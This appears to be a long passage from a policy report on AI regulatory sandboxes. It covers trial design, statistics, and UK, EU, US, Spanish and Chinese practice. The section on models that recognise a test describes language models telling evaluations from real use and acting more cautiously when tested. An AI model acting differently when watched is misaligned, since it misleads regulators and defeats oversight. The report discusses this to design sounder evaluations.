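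Utah has turned to outsiders for some of these skills. Its slides asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 new proposals. On 5 October 2026 the state announced new clinical trials and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators, whom the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approves, will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. That should help the state decide which trials to admit, but a trial also needs people who can look at the logs months later. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than at the start.

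### Evaluators inside the developer

The developer of the underlying model may know things that even full access to the prescription company's logs would not reveal. It may have seen the same fault in another product, or be about to withdraw that version of the model. Embedded evaluators could find this out, because they are outside specialists who work inside the developer's company with access to its staff, models and internal tests.

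In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. It is not clear whether either company has since embedded any evaluators, or whether they would be free to speak to a regulator.

METR reconstructed how hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests what outsiders can learn with enough access. But METR investigated after the attack. An embedded evaluator might notice a weak barrier or a dangerous new behaviour before the model reaches a clinic, and could explain unfamiliar patterns in the logs to the regulator.

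The terms on which evaluators work matter as much as their skill. If the developer chooses the evaluators, pays them and can forbid them to speak, a regulator can't take their silence as evidence that the system has no serious faults. As a condition of the trial, the authority could require the developer to let evaluators report any serious fault in the approved version directly to the authority, and forbid the developer to dismiss them for doing so. A small province has little power to demand this of a large foreign developer, so a national ministry or the AI Office would probably have to negotiate it for all authorities.

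## Evaluating what the trial shows

When the prescription trial ends, the regulator will have logs of 4,000 renewals, the doctors' reviews and a list of complaints. The conclusions it can draw from them depend largely on which comparisons it set up before the first renewal.

### Three questions

| Question | What to measure | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the system work safely? | Serious errors, errors that reached patients, mistaken refusals | Doctors renewing prescriptions in the ordinary way |
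| Did lifting the rule make the difference? | Errors that reached patients, days that patients went without tablets | The same system in clinics where a doctor still signs |
| Did the regulator learn something usable? | Guidance written or rules changed because of the trial | What the regulator expected beforehand, and what a cheaper inquiry could have told it |

An AI system's safety should be judged against current practice, which is rarely perfect. This issue arose in AI Airlock, the sandbox for AI medical devices run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), some of its expert advisers thought that transcription software should make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians conceded that they couldn't guarantee more than 99 percent accuracy themselves.

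The second question is easy to confuse with the first. Suppose the clinics used no AI before the trial, and patients got their tablets faster once it began. The clinics added the software and dropped the signature at the same time. The software alone might explain the improvement, in which case the regulator could restore the signature without slowing delivery. To find out, the regulator needs some clinics that use the software and keep the signature.

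The third question is whether the regulator can learn from the trial. Longo and colleagues distinguish business learning from regulatory learning, and a trial can produce plenty of business learning without any regulatory learning. Before the trial, the regulator could write down what it expects (say, that pharmacists will catch 90 percent of serious errors) and which results would make it keep or change the rule. If no result would surprise the regulator or change its mind, it has nothing to learn from the trial.

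One contributor to the CybeRights Center policy note objects to calling sandboxes laboratories, because they typically have no research question, no hypothesis and no method that would make the results reproducible. That fairly describes many advisory sandboxes. But a trial with a waiver can have all three, and a government that plans to change national law based on the results should insist on them.

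### What counts as an error

Counting a system's disagreements with doctors is easy, but some of them may be the doctors' mistakes. One program in the second phase of AI Airlock, Octopath, examines tissue slides for cancer. It reportedly found 32 percent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If the pathologists' count is the standard, every correct extra finding is scored as a mistake. In the prescription trial, two doctors could judge each sampled renewal without knowing whether the system or a colleague had made it, and a third could settle their disagreements.

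The trial's stated objective is to show whether pharmacists catch serious errors, but at an error rate of 0.5 percent they will see only about 20. If they catch 18, their true success rate could be anywhere between about 68 and 99 percent.

The regulator can improve on this by planting errors. It could slip 100 faulty renewals into the pharmacists' ordinary work, using invented patients so that nobody receives the wrong tablets. If the pharmacists catch 90, the range for their catch rate narrows to roughly 82 to 95 percent. They should know that some renewals are fake, though this may make them more careful than usual.

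The planted errors should also be spread over the whole trial, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Participants in an AI Airlock workshop expected this of doctors using TORTUS, which writes notes from consultations and achieved 98.9 percent precision in real use. They discussed shorter reviews and less editing as warning signs. If the pharmacists catch 95 of every 100 planted errors in the first week and 80 in the last, an average for the whole trial would hide the decline, which is the most important result.

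### From before-and-after to random assignment

The simplest design compares the same clinics before and after the change. It needs only good records, so it is nearly always feasible. All 20 clinics could use the system with the signature for a month and then without it. If the share of patients who run out of tablets falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, the fall might still have other causes, such as the end of the flu season or a newly hired doctor. Clinics that volunteered during an unusually bad month would probably have improved anyway.

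A matched comparison partly solves this problem. The regulator finds 20 similar clinics that keep the signature throughout and follows them over the same two months. If their share falls from 10 to 7 percent, three points of the four-point fall in the trial clinics probably had nothing to do with the waiver. The method requires similar clinics that will share their records. The regulator can match clinics on size and patients' ages but would struggle to match them on the staff's enthusiasm for new technology, which weakens the comparison.

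In a staggered introduction, five clinics drop the signature each month, in an order drawn by lot, until every clinic has dropped it. For the first three months, the regulator can compare clinics with and without the signature at the same time. Cornelli and colleagues similarly compared firms in the British fintech sandbox with firms about to enter it. Staggering suits an authority that can't start everywhere at once, or clinics that would refuse to join if they might never get the waiver. It is also safer, because the other 15 clinics need not start if a fault appears in the first five. But it takes longer, and a model update in the third month would affect the comparison. The design is also much weaker if the region lets the best-prepared clinics go first.

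Random assignment gives the strongest evidence. The regulator randomly picks ten of the 20 clinics to drop the signature, and the other ten keep it until the trial ends. The regulator can first pair similar clinics and toss a coin within each pair, so that the large clinics don't all end up in the same group. This is feasible if there are enough clinics, each agrees beforehand to accept either assignment, and the waiver can apply to only some of them. The trial still only shows what happens in clinics that volunteered.

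Randomizing individual patients would normally give more precise results than randomizing whole clinics. But each pharmacist would handle both signed and unsigned renewals, which might change how they check both kinds.

Delivery robots are most naturally assigned by district, but a city may have too few districts to distinguish the robots' effect from chance. With four districts, there are only six ways to choose two for the robots. Even if the two robot districts had the fewest street accidents, chance alone would produce that result one time in six.

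### Fixing the measures and stopping rules

A regulator that chooses its measures after seeing the results can nearly always find something encouraging. If the waiver has no effect and the regulator tests 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

Testing repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5 to about 14 percent if the regulator tests one measure at five points during the trial and stops at the first significant result. The sandbox plan should therefore name and define one main measure for each question and give the date of the analysis. An unexpected result is still worth reporting, but as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

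The threshold for stopping a trial because of suspected harm can be low, like the plan's existing threshold of five serious errors in the first 250 renewals, because stopping too early means losing some evidence. Stopping early because of apparent success should require much stronger results, since the regulator may then extend a mistake to the whole country.

One of CybeRights Center's contributors wants the legislator itself to set a protocol for sandbox experiments, covering the procedure and the expected outputs, before any experiment starts. A law can require every authority to register its measures in advance, but it should not choose them, because the right measure for a prescription system would reveal little about a delivery robot.

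### How much 4,000 renewals can show

Suppose the doctors check the first 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance is below 5 percent when *p* is above about 1.2 percent, which is called the 95 percent upper limit. The result is therefore compatible with an error rate more than twice the 0.5 percent that the regulator assumed.

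If a trial of *n* independent cases produces no serious errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the serious error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The regulator therefore needs about 3,000 error-free cases to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent. A single serious error among them would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent, and the regulator would need around 4,700 cases in total, with no further serious errors, to bring it back down.

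The trial has 4,000 patients, which looks like enough. But patients at the same clinic share doctors, pharmacists and habits, so the second patient at a clinic adds less information than the first patient at another one. Statisticians describe this with the intra-clinic correlation, which is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. At a correlation of 0.02, the "design effect" for clinics of 200 patients is:

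1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.98

Dividing 4,000 by 4.98 gives about 800, so the trial provides about as much information as 800 independent patients would. If it produced no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be nearly 0.4 percent, instead of the just under 0.1 percent that 4,000 independent patients would give.

| Clinics | Patients at each | Total patients | Equivalent independent patients |
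| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | About 800 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | About 890 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | About 1,340 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | About 2,900 |
| 75 | 200 | 15,000 | About 3,010 |

Doubling the number of patients at the same 20 clinics adds almost no information, and with this correlation 20 clinics can never provide more than 1,000 independent patients would. Spreading the same 4,000 patients over 200 clinics helps far more, but someone then has to visit every clinic and train its staff.

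The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption, and a trial without errors can't confirm it. The regulator should estimate it from earlier clinic records and show how much the results depend on it. At 0.01 the trial would be equivalent to about 1,340 independent patients, and at 0.05 only about 365.

A good overall result gives even less assurance about small groups of patients. DeepX Health, whose AI Airlock case concerned skin lesions, raised this problem for patients with darker skin, who are scarce in British data. If 200 of the prescription trial's patients take blood thinners and none suffers a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate for that group is still 1.5 percent, even if all 200 cases are independent.

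Comparing groups requires even more data. If the regulator randomly picks ten clinics to drop the signature, each group provides about as much information as 400 independent patients. The trial would then have roughly a three in four chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent in the share of patients who run out of tablets. But if dropping the signature doubled serious errors from 0.5 to 1 percent, the trial would fail to detect the increase nearly nine times out of ten.

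A trial of this size is therefore much better at finding the benefit than the harm. A press release reporting that patients got their tablets sooner "with no significant increase in errors" could be accurate and still badly mislead parliament. Evaluators should always state how large an increase in harm the trial could have missed.

### Harm too rare to observe

The regulator would need about 30,000 independent cases without a fatal error to show, with the same confidence, that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals. With clinics of 200 patients and the same correlation, it would need about 150,000 patients at 750 clinics. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million renewals, it would need three million independent cases without one, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before the trial ended.

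Adding patients to the trial would not reveal a disaster that depends on conditions the trial never meets. For example, an attacker may wait until the system serves the whole country, or the drug database may fail for the first time a year after the trial. Even a decade-long trial could reveal nothing about either risk if no attack or database failure occurred during it.

For such harm the regulator needs different evidence. It can have specialists attack the system and deliberately disconnect the database, and it can check that the system lacks the permissions to do the worst things. These tests can reveal one way the system could cause such harm, but they can't prove that there are no others. The evaluation should state that the 4,000 renewals don't rule out such harm, so that nobody later cites them as proof of safety.

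### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the system will behave after the trial as it did during it, which is less certain with an advanced model. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently, but if it is more cautious when its input looks like a test, the trial will make it appear safer than it is.

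Most cases in a live trial are real, so the model is less likely to recognise a test than it would be in a laboratory. To keep it that way, the regulator can leave words such as "sandbox" and "trial" out of the instructions and records that the model reads. Any test cases the regulator adds should arrive through the same channel as real requests and have the same untidy spelling. The regulator can then compare the model's behaviour on those cases with its behaviour on similar real ones, and again after the trial. A difference would be a warning, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have taken both sets for real cases or both for tests.

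### Spain's first cohort

According to Marcelin, Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act that December. Spain did not lift any rules, so the trial could not show whether people would be safe if a rule were lifted.

The sandbox produced guidelines that other companies can read and use, but they appeared about six months before it closed, so they can't contain everything the authority learned. Neither Marcelin nor the ministry's press account gives error rates for the 12 systems or compares participants with companies outside the sandbox. It is therefore unknown whether participants complied sooner or better than they would have with the guidelines alone.

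Spain received 44 applications and chose 12, so the companies it turned away could serve as a comparison group. They would differ from the chosen companies, though, presumably because Spain picked the more promising ones. If an authority fills some places by lottery among qualified applicants to guard against favouritism, it also gets a fair comparison group. It then only has to ask the applicants who were not drawn how they are doing two years later.

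### AI Airlock

AI Airlock has published far more detail. Its pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025 and accepted five of 40 applicants, and four finished. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the pilot's one well-designed comparison at length. AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, a program that answers doctors' questions from official clinical guidelines, against ChatGPT-4o. Doctors received randomly assigned questions and used one system or the other without knowing which. The company had calculated in advance that it would need 406 answers.

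SmartGuideline produced no invented or unsupported content in 436 answers, while ChatGPT-4o produced some in 23 of 436. In 12 of those 23 answers, the information was correct but the source did not support it. These results are strong evidence that SmartGuideline does better on this measure, but weaker evidence that it never invents anything. Even if the answers were independent, the upper limit on its rate of invented or unsupported content would be about 0.7 percent.

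An earlier version of SmartGuideline also produced no fabrications, but it failed to answer 8.5 percent of questions, while ChatGPT-4o answered all of them. The company reduced the failure rate to 1.1 percent by the main test. If it had measured only fabrications, it would have found no fault in the earlier version.

The comparison also leaves out a doctor who looks up the guideline, which is the alternative that matters most to a hospital. AutoMedica had no time to test that. The company ran the study on its own product, and the MHRA's team did not see the datasets that the participants used. The regulator accepted this because it wanted to find gaps in the rules and was not certifying anything.

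The other pilot projects were more exploratory. Newton's Tree monitored an AI product at two hospitals, reviewed 180 reports and found signs that clinicians at one hospital relied on it too much. Two hospitals are too few to tell whether the product, the workload or the staff on duty caused this. Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another to evaluate them, and the MHRA warned that the second model might share the first's errors.

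The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. Four went only through workshops in which experts discussed hypothetical situations. The other three also had virtual and "real-world" tests, but MHRA defines "real-world" tests as tests on past or artificial data, kept separate from patients' treatment. MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) makes clear that the companies carried out all the tests and analyses themselves. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) had already described the pilot's tests as a snapshot of the companies' wider work.

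TORTUS tested a safeguard against users who try to manipulate its system into going beyond its purpose. The safeguard worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because the doctors using the system weren't trying to manipulate it. It may still be worth having in case someone does, but a regulator that had seen only the virtual tests would have expected it to help in everyday use.

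Elsewhere, the same report states that signs of content outside the product's purpose appeared in about 39 percent of real notes without active safeguards and about 20 percent with them. It doesn't reconcile this with the first result. The second comparison may include other safeguards or rest on few notes. The report doesn't give the number of notes, so readers can't judge whether the fall was due to chance. A fall of this size could be chance with 40 notes in each group, but would be unlikely to be with 400.

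Neither phase lifted a rule for patients' care, so neither could show what happens without one. AI Airlock did better on the third question. Its second phase produced 31 recommendations, several of them about plans that let a company make agreed updates without a new approval each time. Participants had called the lack of legal provisions for such plans a significant barrier, and a draft law with those provisions appeared while MHRA was writing up the results. The sandbox may have helped bring about the provisions, but regulators in several countries were already working on the idea.

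MHRA also paid outsiders to evaluate the programme. A University of Nottingham team held 29 interview sessions with 25 people during the pilot, and the research agency Woodnewton used interviews, observation and surveys in the second phase. Participants were very satisfied, though their most consistent complaint was that the regulator's guidance wasn't clear enough. The evaluations had no comparison group, so they show how people experienced the sandbox but not whether it brought safe products to patients sooner. A CybeRights Center contributor sees a similar gap in the EU, which claims to base policy on evidence but has included sandboxes in many laws with little replicable proof that they work.

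### The London trial

MHRA's next project is much closer to the prescription trial. London Region I will let up to ten manufacturers use AI devices in live clinical settings, and MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* promises "robust real-world evidence on safety and effectiveness". The devices must not yet be on the UK market for the purpose being tested. According to MHRA's entry form, manufacturers will therefore need an exceptional use authorisation, so the trial includes a waiver.

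The form lists preventing heart disease, neighbourhood health services and wider use of the NHS App as priorities. HTN's *MHRA AI regulatory sandbox for London calls for expressions of interest* (2026) reported in August that the regulator was looking for participants. Compare the Cloud's *UK regulator launches AI medical device sandbox to accelerate NHS adoption* gives December 2028 as the end date, so results are some way off.

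Manufacturers must promise to help assess the programme, but neither the launch statement nor the form specifies a comparison group. There is still time to create one. Any eligible NHS provider may be accepted, so a popular device could have more willing clinics than its maker can equip at once. MHRA could draw lots to decide which clinics start first and use the others for comparison while they wait. This would take little effort if MHRA planned the draw before installation began, but an equivalent comparison would be almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

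Results from ten different devices also can't be pooled as if they came from one device. If each device goes to only two or three clinics, the MHRA may learn a good deal about running such trials but very little about how safe any one device is. Testing fewer devices, each in more clinics, would give it better evidence on safety.

### Publishing failed trials

The published record can be misleading even when individual trials are sound, because under the EU rules the authority needs a company's consent to publish its exit report. Suppose 12 companies finish their trials and half succeed. If five of the six successful companies consent but only one of the others does, five of the six published reports will be favourable. The success rate among published reports will then be 83 percent, although the actual rate is 50 percent.

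AI Airlock's record of disclosing unfavorable results is mixed. MHRA reported that the safeguard made no difference in real use and that the early program left questions unanswered, findings a company might have preferred to keep quiet. But the pilot report includes case studies of only the four participants that finished. The fifth might have left for a mundane reason, such as a lack of staff, or for one that would have taught other companies more than the four successes did.

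Several of CybeRights Center's contributors consider failed trials especially valuable because they show which safeguards don't work outside the laboratory. One contributor would let almost every result inform policy but would never accept a failed trial as an argument for weaker rules. That goes too far as a general principle, since a trial might fail because the rule demands something pointless. A more defensible view, and the more common one in the note, is that a company's difficulty in meeting a requirement isn't enough to justify lowering it, and may only mean that the authority should explain it better.

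The simplest remedy is to ask companies for consent at the start, when nobody knows how the trial will end. The terms of participation could require every company to accept a short public record of the question, the main measure, the number of cases, the result, and the reason for any early stop. The authority would open the record before the first renewal, so that an abandoned trial would leave a visibly incomplete record. Companies could keep trade secrets in a confidential file, but the prescription company could not keep the number of wrong doses there.

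## Ending a trial and extending what worked

The waiver expires on the last day of the prescription trial, and from the next day a doctor must again sign every renewal. The regulator should choose among five courses of action before the waiver expires.

| Choice | When it fits | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | The system caused harm, or the benefit was too small to matter | A credible sign of serious harm, or results that rule out a useful gain |
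| Repeat | The results are unclear, or the model changed halfway | A specific question that a second trial could answer |
| Enlarge in stages | The trial went well, but the clinics or patients were not typical | Safe results for the current version, and a test at each stage that could end the expansion |
| Approve the product | This system is safe enough to sell | An ordinary assessment of the version that will go on sale |
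| Change the rule for everyone | People are safe without the rule, whichever company supplies the system | Results from several systems in ordinary clinics, and a safeguard to replace the rule |

Changing the rule needs the most evidence because it affects every patient and is slow to reverse.

The regulator should announce whichever course it chooses. In China, unsuccessful policy pilots mostly just stop expanding, and the government explicitly cancels very few, according to *Policy Experimentation in China*. This spares officials embarrassment, but other cities may then repeat the mistake. The EU's Council Recommendation of December 2026 calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, The Brussels Times reports. Under the American SANDBOX Act, a company withdrawing a product during the first two-year period would have to report, at least 30 days beforehand,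 what it had done to protect consumers from the withdrawal.

### Extending a product or a rule

A good trial can justify approving the product, changing the rule, both or neither. Suppose the prescription system did well because the company gave pharmacists each patient's full record and a list of dangerous drug combinations. That result supports approving this system on the condition that the company keeps providing both, but it is a poor reason to waive the signature requirement for every other company.

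The system might instead keep misreading doses while doctors in the comparison clinics sign the same wrong renewals without noticing. The product should then fail the trial, but the signature rule also looks useless against this kind of error. The regulator should look for a better safeguard before deciding to keep the rule.

Approving a product and changing a rule are often decisions for different bodies. If the medicines regulator approves the software and the signature rule stays, the company can sell the software but doctors must still sign. The software still has to pass its own assessment even if parliament abolishes the signature rule.

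A middle course is to replace the rule with a condition that any company can meet. The new law might require either a doctor's signature or a check by a pharmacist who can see the full record and uses a system that meets a published error limit. This would extend the whole arrangement the trial tested, including the pharmacist, and keep out systems much worse than the one in the trial.

### The EU's exit report and written proof

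An EU authority must give each participant an exit report on the activities in the sandbox, their results and the lessons learned. If the participant asks, the authority must also provide written proof of the activities completed successfully. Both duties come from Article 57(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. A company that passed only half its tests could presumably get written proof for that half, while the exit report would cover all of them.

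The company can use these documents in its conformity assessment. For some systems, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out this assessment. Notified bodies and the authorities that monitor the market must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up their work. A notified body assessing the prescription system, for example, might use the trial's records of pharmacists' checks instead of asking for a new study of human oversight.

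How much time this saves depends on what the trial covered. The European Commission's 2025 draft envisaged projects covering several or all aspects of the conformity assessment. If the prescription trial didn't examine cybersecurity, the notified body would have to assess it from the beginning. The saving also shrinks if the company replaces the model after the trial, because the report then describes the earlier system.

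Neither document is an approval. According to the preamble that Europalov reproduces, leaving a sandbox also gives no presumption of conformity, so an assessor can't start by assuming that the system complies. Under the draft, the documents also lacked the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. A declaration of conformity is the provider's formal acceptance of responsibility for meeting the law.

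There are good reasons to keep sandbox trials separate from product approval. The sandbox authority advises the company on the product's design, so by approving the product it would partly be approving its own advice. Approval on exit would also give participants a route to market closed to rivals who didn't get a place.

A similar conflict could arise for notified bodies. The draft encouraged participants to talk to a notified body during the trial. The adopted preamble lets notified bodies take part to learn about the project early, but their involvement must not compromise their later tasks. A notified body that helped choose the tests would have an interest in finding them adequate. To reduce this conflict, it could assign the final assessment to people who had no part in the sandbox.

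The Act does not explain how an assessor should take an unfavourable report "positively" into account. The most sensible reading is that assessors should be willing to rely on the report, whether or not it helps the company. But the Act permits companies to use the documents and does not require it, so a company with an unfavourable report might leave it out of its application. Notified bodies should therefore ask every applicant whether its system has been in a sandbox.

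Under Article 57(8), the Commission and the European AI Board need the company's agreement to see the exit report, so the company can withhold it from them as well as from the public. An authority that can't publish the report can still put its general lessons into guidance, as Spain did with its guidelines of December 2025. Other companies can then benefit from the trial without seeing the participant's secrets.

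### Making a waiver permanent in the UK

The UK government first proposed the AI Growth Lab in a call for evidence from DSIT, then its science and technology department. *AI Growth Lab* (2025) envisaged that the Lab would recommend ways to turn successful pilots into new guidance, codes of practice or amended laws. Ministers might also get a power to make a tested change permanent by secondary legislation, which they write under powers given by an Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject such legislation but can't amend it.

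The department wanted to spare participants a "cliff-edge" at the end of a pilot, when a company might have to switch off a working product while waiting for Parliament to find time for a bill. It also wanted other businesses to benefit from the reform.

A service may have to stop abruptly when its trial ends, but a limited power to continue it would solve this problem. The law could let existing participants continue for, say, six months after the trial, on the same conditions and without taking new patients, while the government decides whether to make the change permanent. The government would then be under less pressure to make it permanent just to keep a service running.

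The proposed power needs limits because the Lab would run the pilots and then recommend which should become law. An Act could require an independent evaluation before ministers use the power, and could let them make permanent only the change the pilot tested. For example, if pharmacists checked every renewal during the prescription trial, ministers could not use its results to abolish the signature unless they also required that check.

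DSIT also proposed "red lines", rules that no pilot could modify, and intended them to include safety provisions. Yet one of its main examples was a pilot in which AI would work autonomously in radiology, where British radiation law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for each medical exposure and for interpreting the scan. Because that requirement is itself a safety rule, the two proposals are compatible only if the red lines protect the level of safety and not the particular rule. Parliament would have to settle this before the first pilot, or ministers could later argue that almost any safety rule was open to permanent change.

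### The American bill's route through Congress

The SANDBOX Act would leave the final decision to Congress. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the process would have four steps:

1. By early May each year, the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sends Congress a "special message". It lists the rules that he or she wants to amend or repeal because participants could operate safely without them.
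2. Any member of Congress may introduce a joint resolution that repeals or amends some or all of those rules.
3. The committees have ten legislative days to act on it. If they don't, the resolution moves on without them. The House debates it for no more than two hours.
4. Congress must finish within 60 legislative days of receiving the message. Once the resolution becomes law, the changes take effect immediately.

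Elected legislators would therefore vote on each package but have little time to study it. A single resolution could cover the prescription rule, a lending rule and a drone rule, so a member who wanted only one of the changes might have to accept all three.

The required evidence is also limited. The Director must give the number of waivers for each rule and explain why each rule on the list should change, but the message doesn't have to contain error rates or a comparison with companies that still followed the rule. Another clause lets the Director recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", apparently even if no trial has tested its removal. The Director must also explain why Congress should amend or repeal rules that agencies refused to waive, which, taken literally, leaves the Director no room to agree with the agency.

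In the Senate, the bill prevents opponents from delaying the start of debate but doesn't expressly limit the debate itself. A minority could perhaps still block a resolution by refusing to end debate. If so, the fast route might be much slower than it looks, and companies would depend on renewing their waivers.

### Waivers that become the rule

Under the American bill, renewals could make the vote in Congress almost irrelevant. The Director normally has to renew a waiver on request, for up to ten years in all. Suppose that after six years, companies with waivers handle 80 percent of repeat prescriptions. The signature rule would still be law, but it would apply only to the other 20 percent, even though Congress had never decided to abolish it.

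By then, returning to the old rule would be difficult. Clinics might have given other work to the doctors who used to sign renewals, and patients would expect their tablets the same day. The longer the exemption lasted, the fewer clinics would still require a signature, so the authority would also have lost most of the comparison group it needs to find out whether the exemption is safe.

The bill closes the whole programme 12 years after it begins. A waiver granted in the fifth year could run for ten years only if it continued after the programme closed, and the bill doesn't explain what would happen to such a waiver. Companies would have good reason to ask Congress for another extension.

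Utah's limit of 36 months is safer in this respect. A fixed limit can cut off a useful trial, but the authority could allow an exception if the company names an open question that the trial can answer. Any renewal should also keep the cap on patients, so a company can't turn a trial into a national business by waiting. After the last renewal, whoever made the rule should have to announce whether they will keep, amend or repeal it.

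### What 633 Chinese experiments reveal

Even an honest, well-supervised trial can give a misleading picture of the whole country. The best evidence is *Policy Experimentation in China*, by Shaoda Wang and David Yang (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025). The detailed figures come from the earlier working papers.

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 Chinese government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mention experimental sites or zones. From these they identified 633 policy experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions, on policies ranging from carbon trading to farm insurance. They recorded where each experiment took place, when it expanded and whether the policy went national. About 54 percent of the policies went national.

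To measure how the government chose sites, they compared income per person in the test areas with income elsewhere in the year before each experiment. They compared counties only with others in the same province, so that a rich province would not distort the result. In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the test areas were richer on average. If ministries had chosen the sites at random, the figure would have been around half. The income difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in about half of the experiments.

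Promotion explains part of this pattern. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22 percent better chance of promotion, while those in failed experiments had no such advantage. Wang and Yang used age, time in office and rank to estimate how much each leader stood to gain from a good record, and found that leaders with more to gain took on more experiments. Ministries also assigned about 29 percent more experiments to a province when their new minister had previously worked there. Wang and Yang estimate that such misaligned incentives explain nearly half of the bias towards richer places.

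Local politicians also tried harder during the experiments. Wang and Yang compared test counties' spending in the budget category relevant to the policy with their spending in other categories, and with spending in the same category by counties outside the experiment. Test counties spent about 5 percent more in the relevant category, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain from promotion. When the policy went national, the other counties did not increase their spending. The experiments had therefore tested the policy together with extra spending that most of the country did not get.

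The central government seems to have only partly allowed for this. Some counties received unexpected income from land sales during an experiment, for reasons unrelated to the policy. Doubling a county's land income raised the chance that the policy would go national by 2.9 percentage points. The chance rose by about 7 points if a more ambitious leader, with career incentives one standard deviation stronger, happened to take over a test area. In both cases, the government apparently credited the policy for the county's good fortune.

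After policies were adopted nationwide, places that resembled the test areas benefited more than others, so the choice of sites may have widened the gap between rich and poor regions. On average, their effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the test areas than inside them.

For example, Chinese provinces began in 2003 to manage some counties directly, bypassing the city governments between them. The first counties were mostly well off and benefited, but poorer counties that joined later did worse than before. Wang and Yang project that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the reform had been extended nationwide, which it never was. Testing it in poorer counties may have prevented a mistake, though the study doesn't establish why the government stopped.

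### How far the Chinese findings reach

Administrative capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for starting in richer places, because Wang and Yang found that this bias was slightly stronger for simple experiments involving one ministry than for complex ones involving several. Capacity may still justify the choice in particular cases. A poor county might lack the staff to run a complicated policy, and its failure would then reveal little about the policy itself.

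The study has other limits. It includes only experiments that the central government formally endorsed, so it misses local attempts that failed earlier. It doesn't compare China with a country that adopts policies without testing them, and even a biased trial may prevent a disaster. The 74 percent figure concerns economic growth, which is a poor measure of success for a policy on schools or farm insurance. And since 46 percent of the experiments never became national policy, the government didn't accept every favourable local report.

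Evidence from other countries is mixed. Wang and Yang cite research on an American energy-saving programme whose first sites were also unusually favourable, and on American "nudge" trials whose effects shrank when governments scaled them up. They also cite studies that found little such bias among American states that adopted policies early, or in trials of microcredit and cash payments run by two research organisations. Biased site selection is therefore a risk that an authority can reduce, and the 74 percent is not a discount to apply to every trial.

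AI sandboxes create some of the same incentives. Keen clinics volunteer first, the host region wants the trial to succeed, and the company has a reason to send its best engineers to it. An authority that wants to extend the results therefore has to estimate what would happen without these advantages.

### From the trial result to the national gain

Suppose the trial ran only in well-equipped clinics. The share of patients who got their tablets within two days rose by 10 percentage points. But such clinics serve only a quarter of the country's patients, and ordinary clinics, with older computers and incomplete records, would gain just 4 points. The average national gain is then:

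0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points

The trial clinics also had extra staff who answered questions and corrected records. If 2 points of the gain in each group depend on such staff, and the government won't pay for them everywhere, the calculation becomes:

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 points

| | Share of patients | Gain with trial staff | Gain without trial staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-equipped clinics | 25 percent | 10 points | 8 points |
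| Ordinary clinics | 75 percent | 4 points | 2 points |
| Whole country | 100 percent | 5.5 points | 3.5 points |

The country would get about a third of the gain that the trial reported, even though nobody falsified any data. If the government considers the change worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 5 points, correcting for the extra staff is enough to reverse the decision. The government could instead pay for the extra staff permanently, but it should then include them in the cost of the reform.

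The regulator has to include some ordinary clinics, because it can't get the figure for them by studying the good ones. It can measure the effect of the extra staff by withdrawing them from half the clinics, chosen at random, for the last month of the trial.

Harm, by contrast, may grow. If the whole country used the system for 10 million renewals a year at the earlier rates, 0.5 percent would contain a serious error and pharmacists would miss one in ten of those, harming about 5,000 patients. If pharmacists serving ordinary clinics are busier and miss one in five, the figure rises to 8,750. The regulator would then have to compare the system's harm with that from ordinary renewals. If doctors' own mistakes harm 6,000 patients a year, the change looks safer under the first assumption and more dangerous under the second.

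### What changes when AI spreads

An AI system often changes more than a vaccine does when a country extends it to more people, because its users, attackers and software can all change.

**New users** bring cases that the trial didn't cover. Some patients will type in another language, ask on behalf of a parent or upload a photograph of the wrong bottle. Clinics that didn't volunteer for the trial may use the system in ways the company didn't intend, for example by treating its proposals as final.

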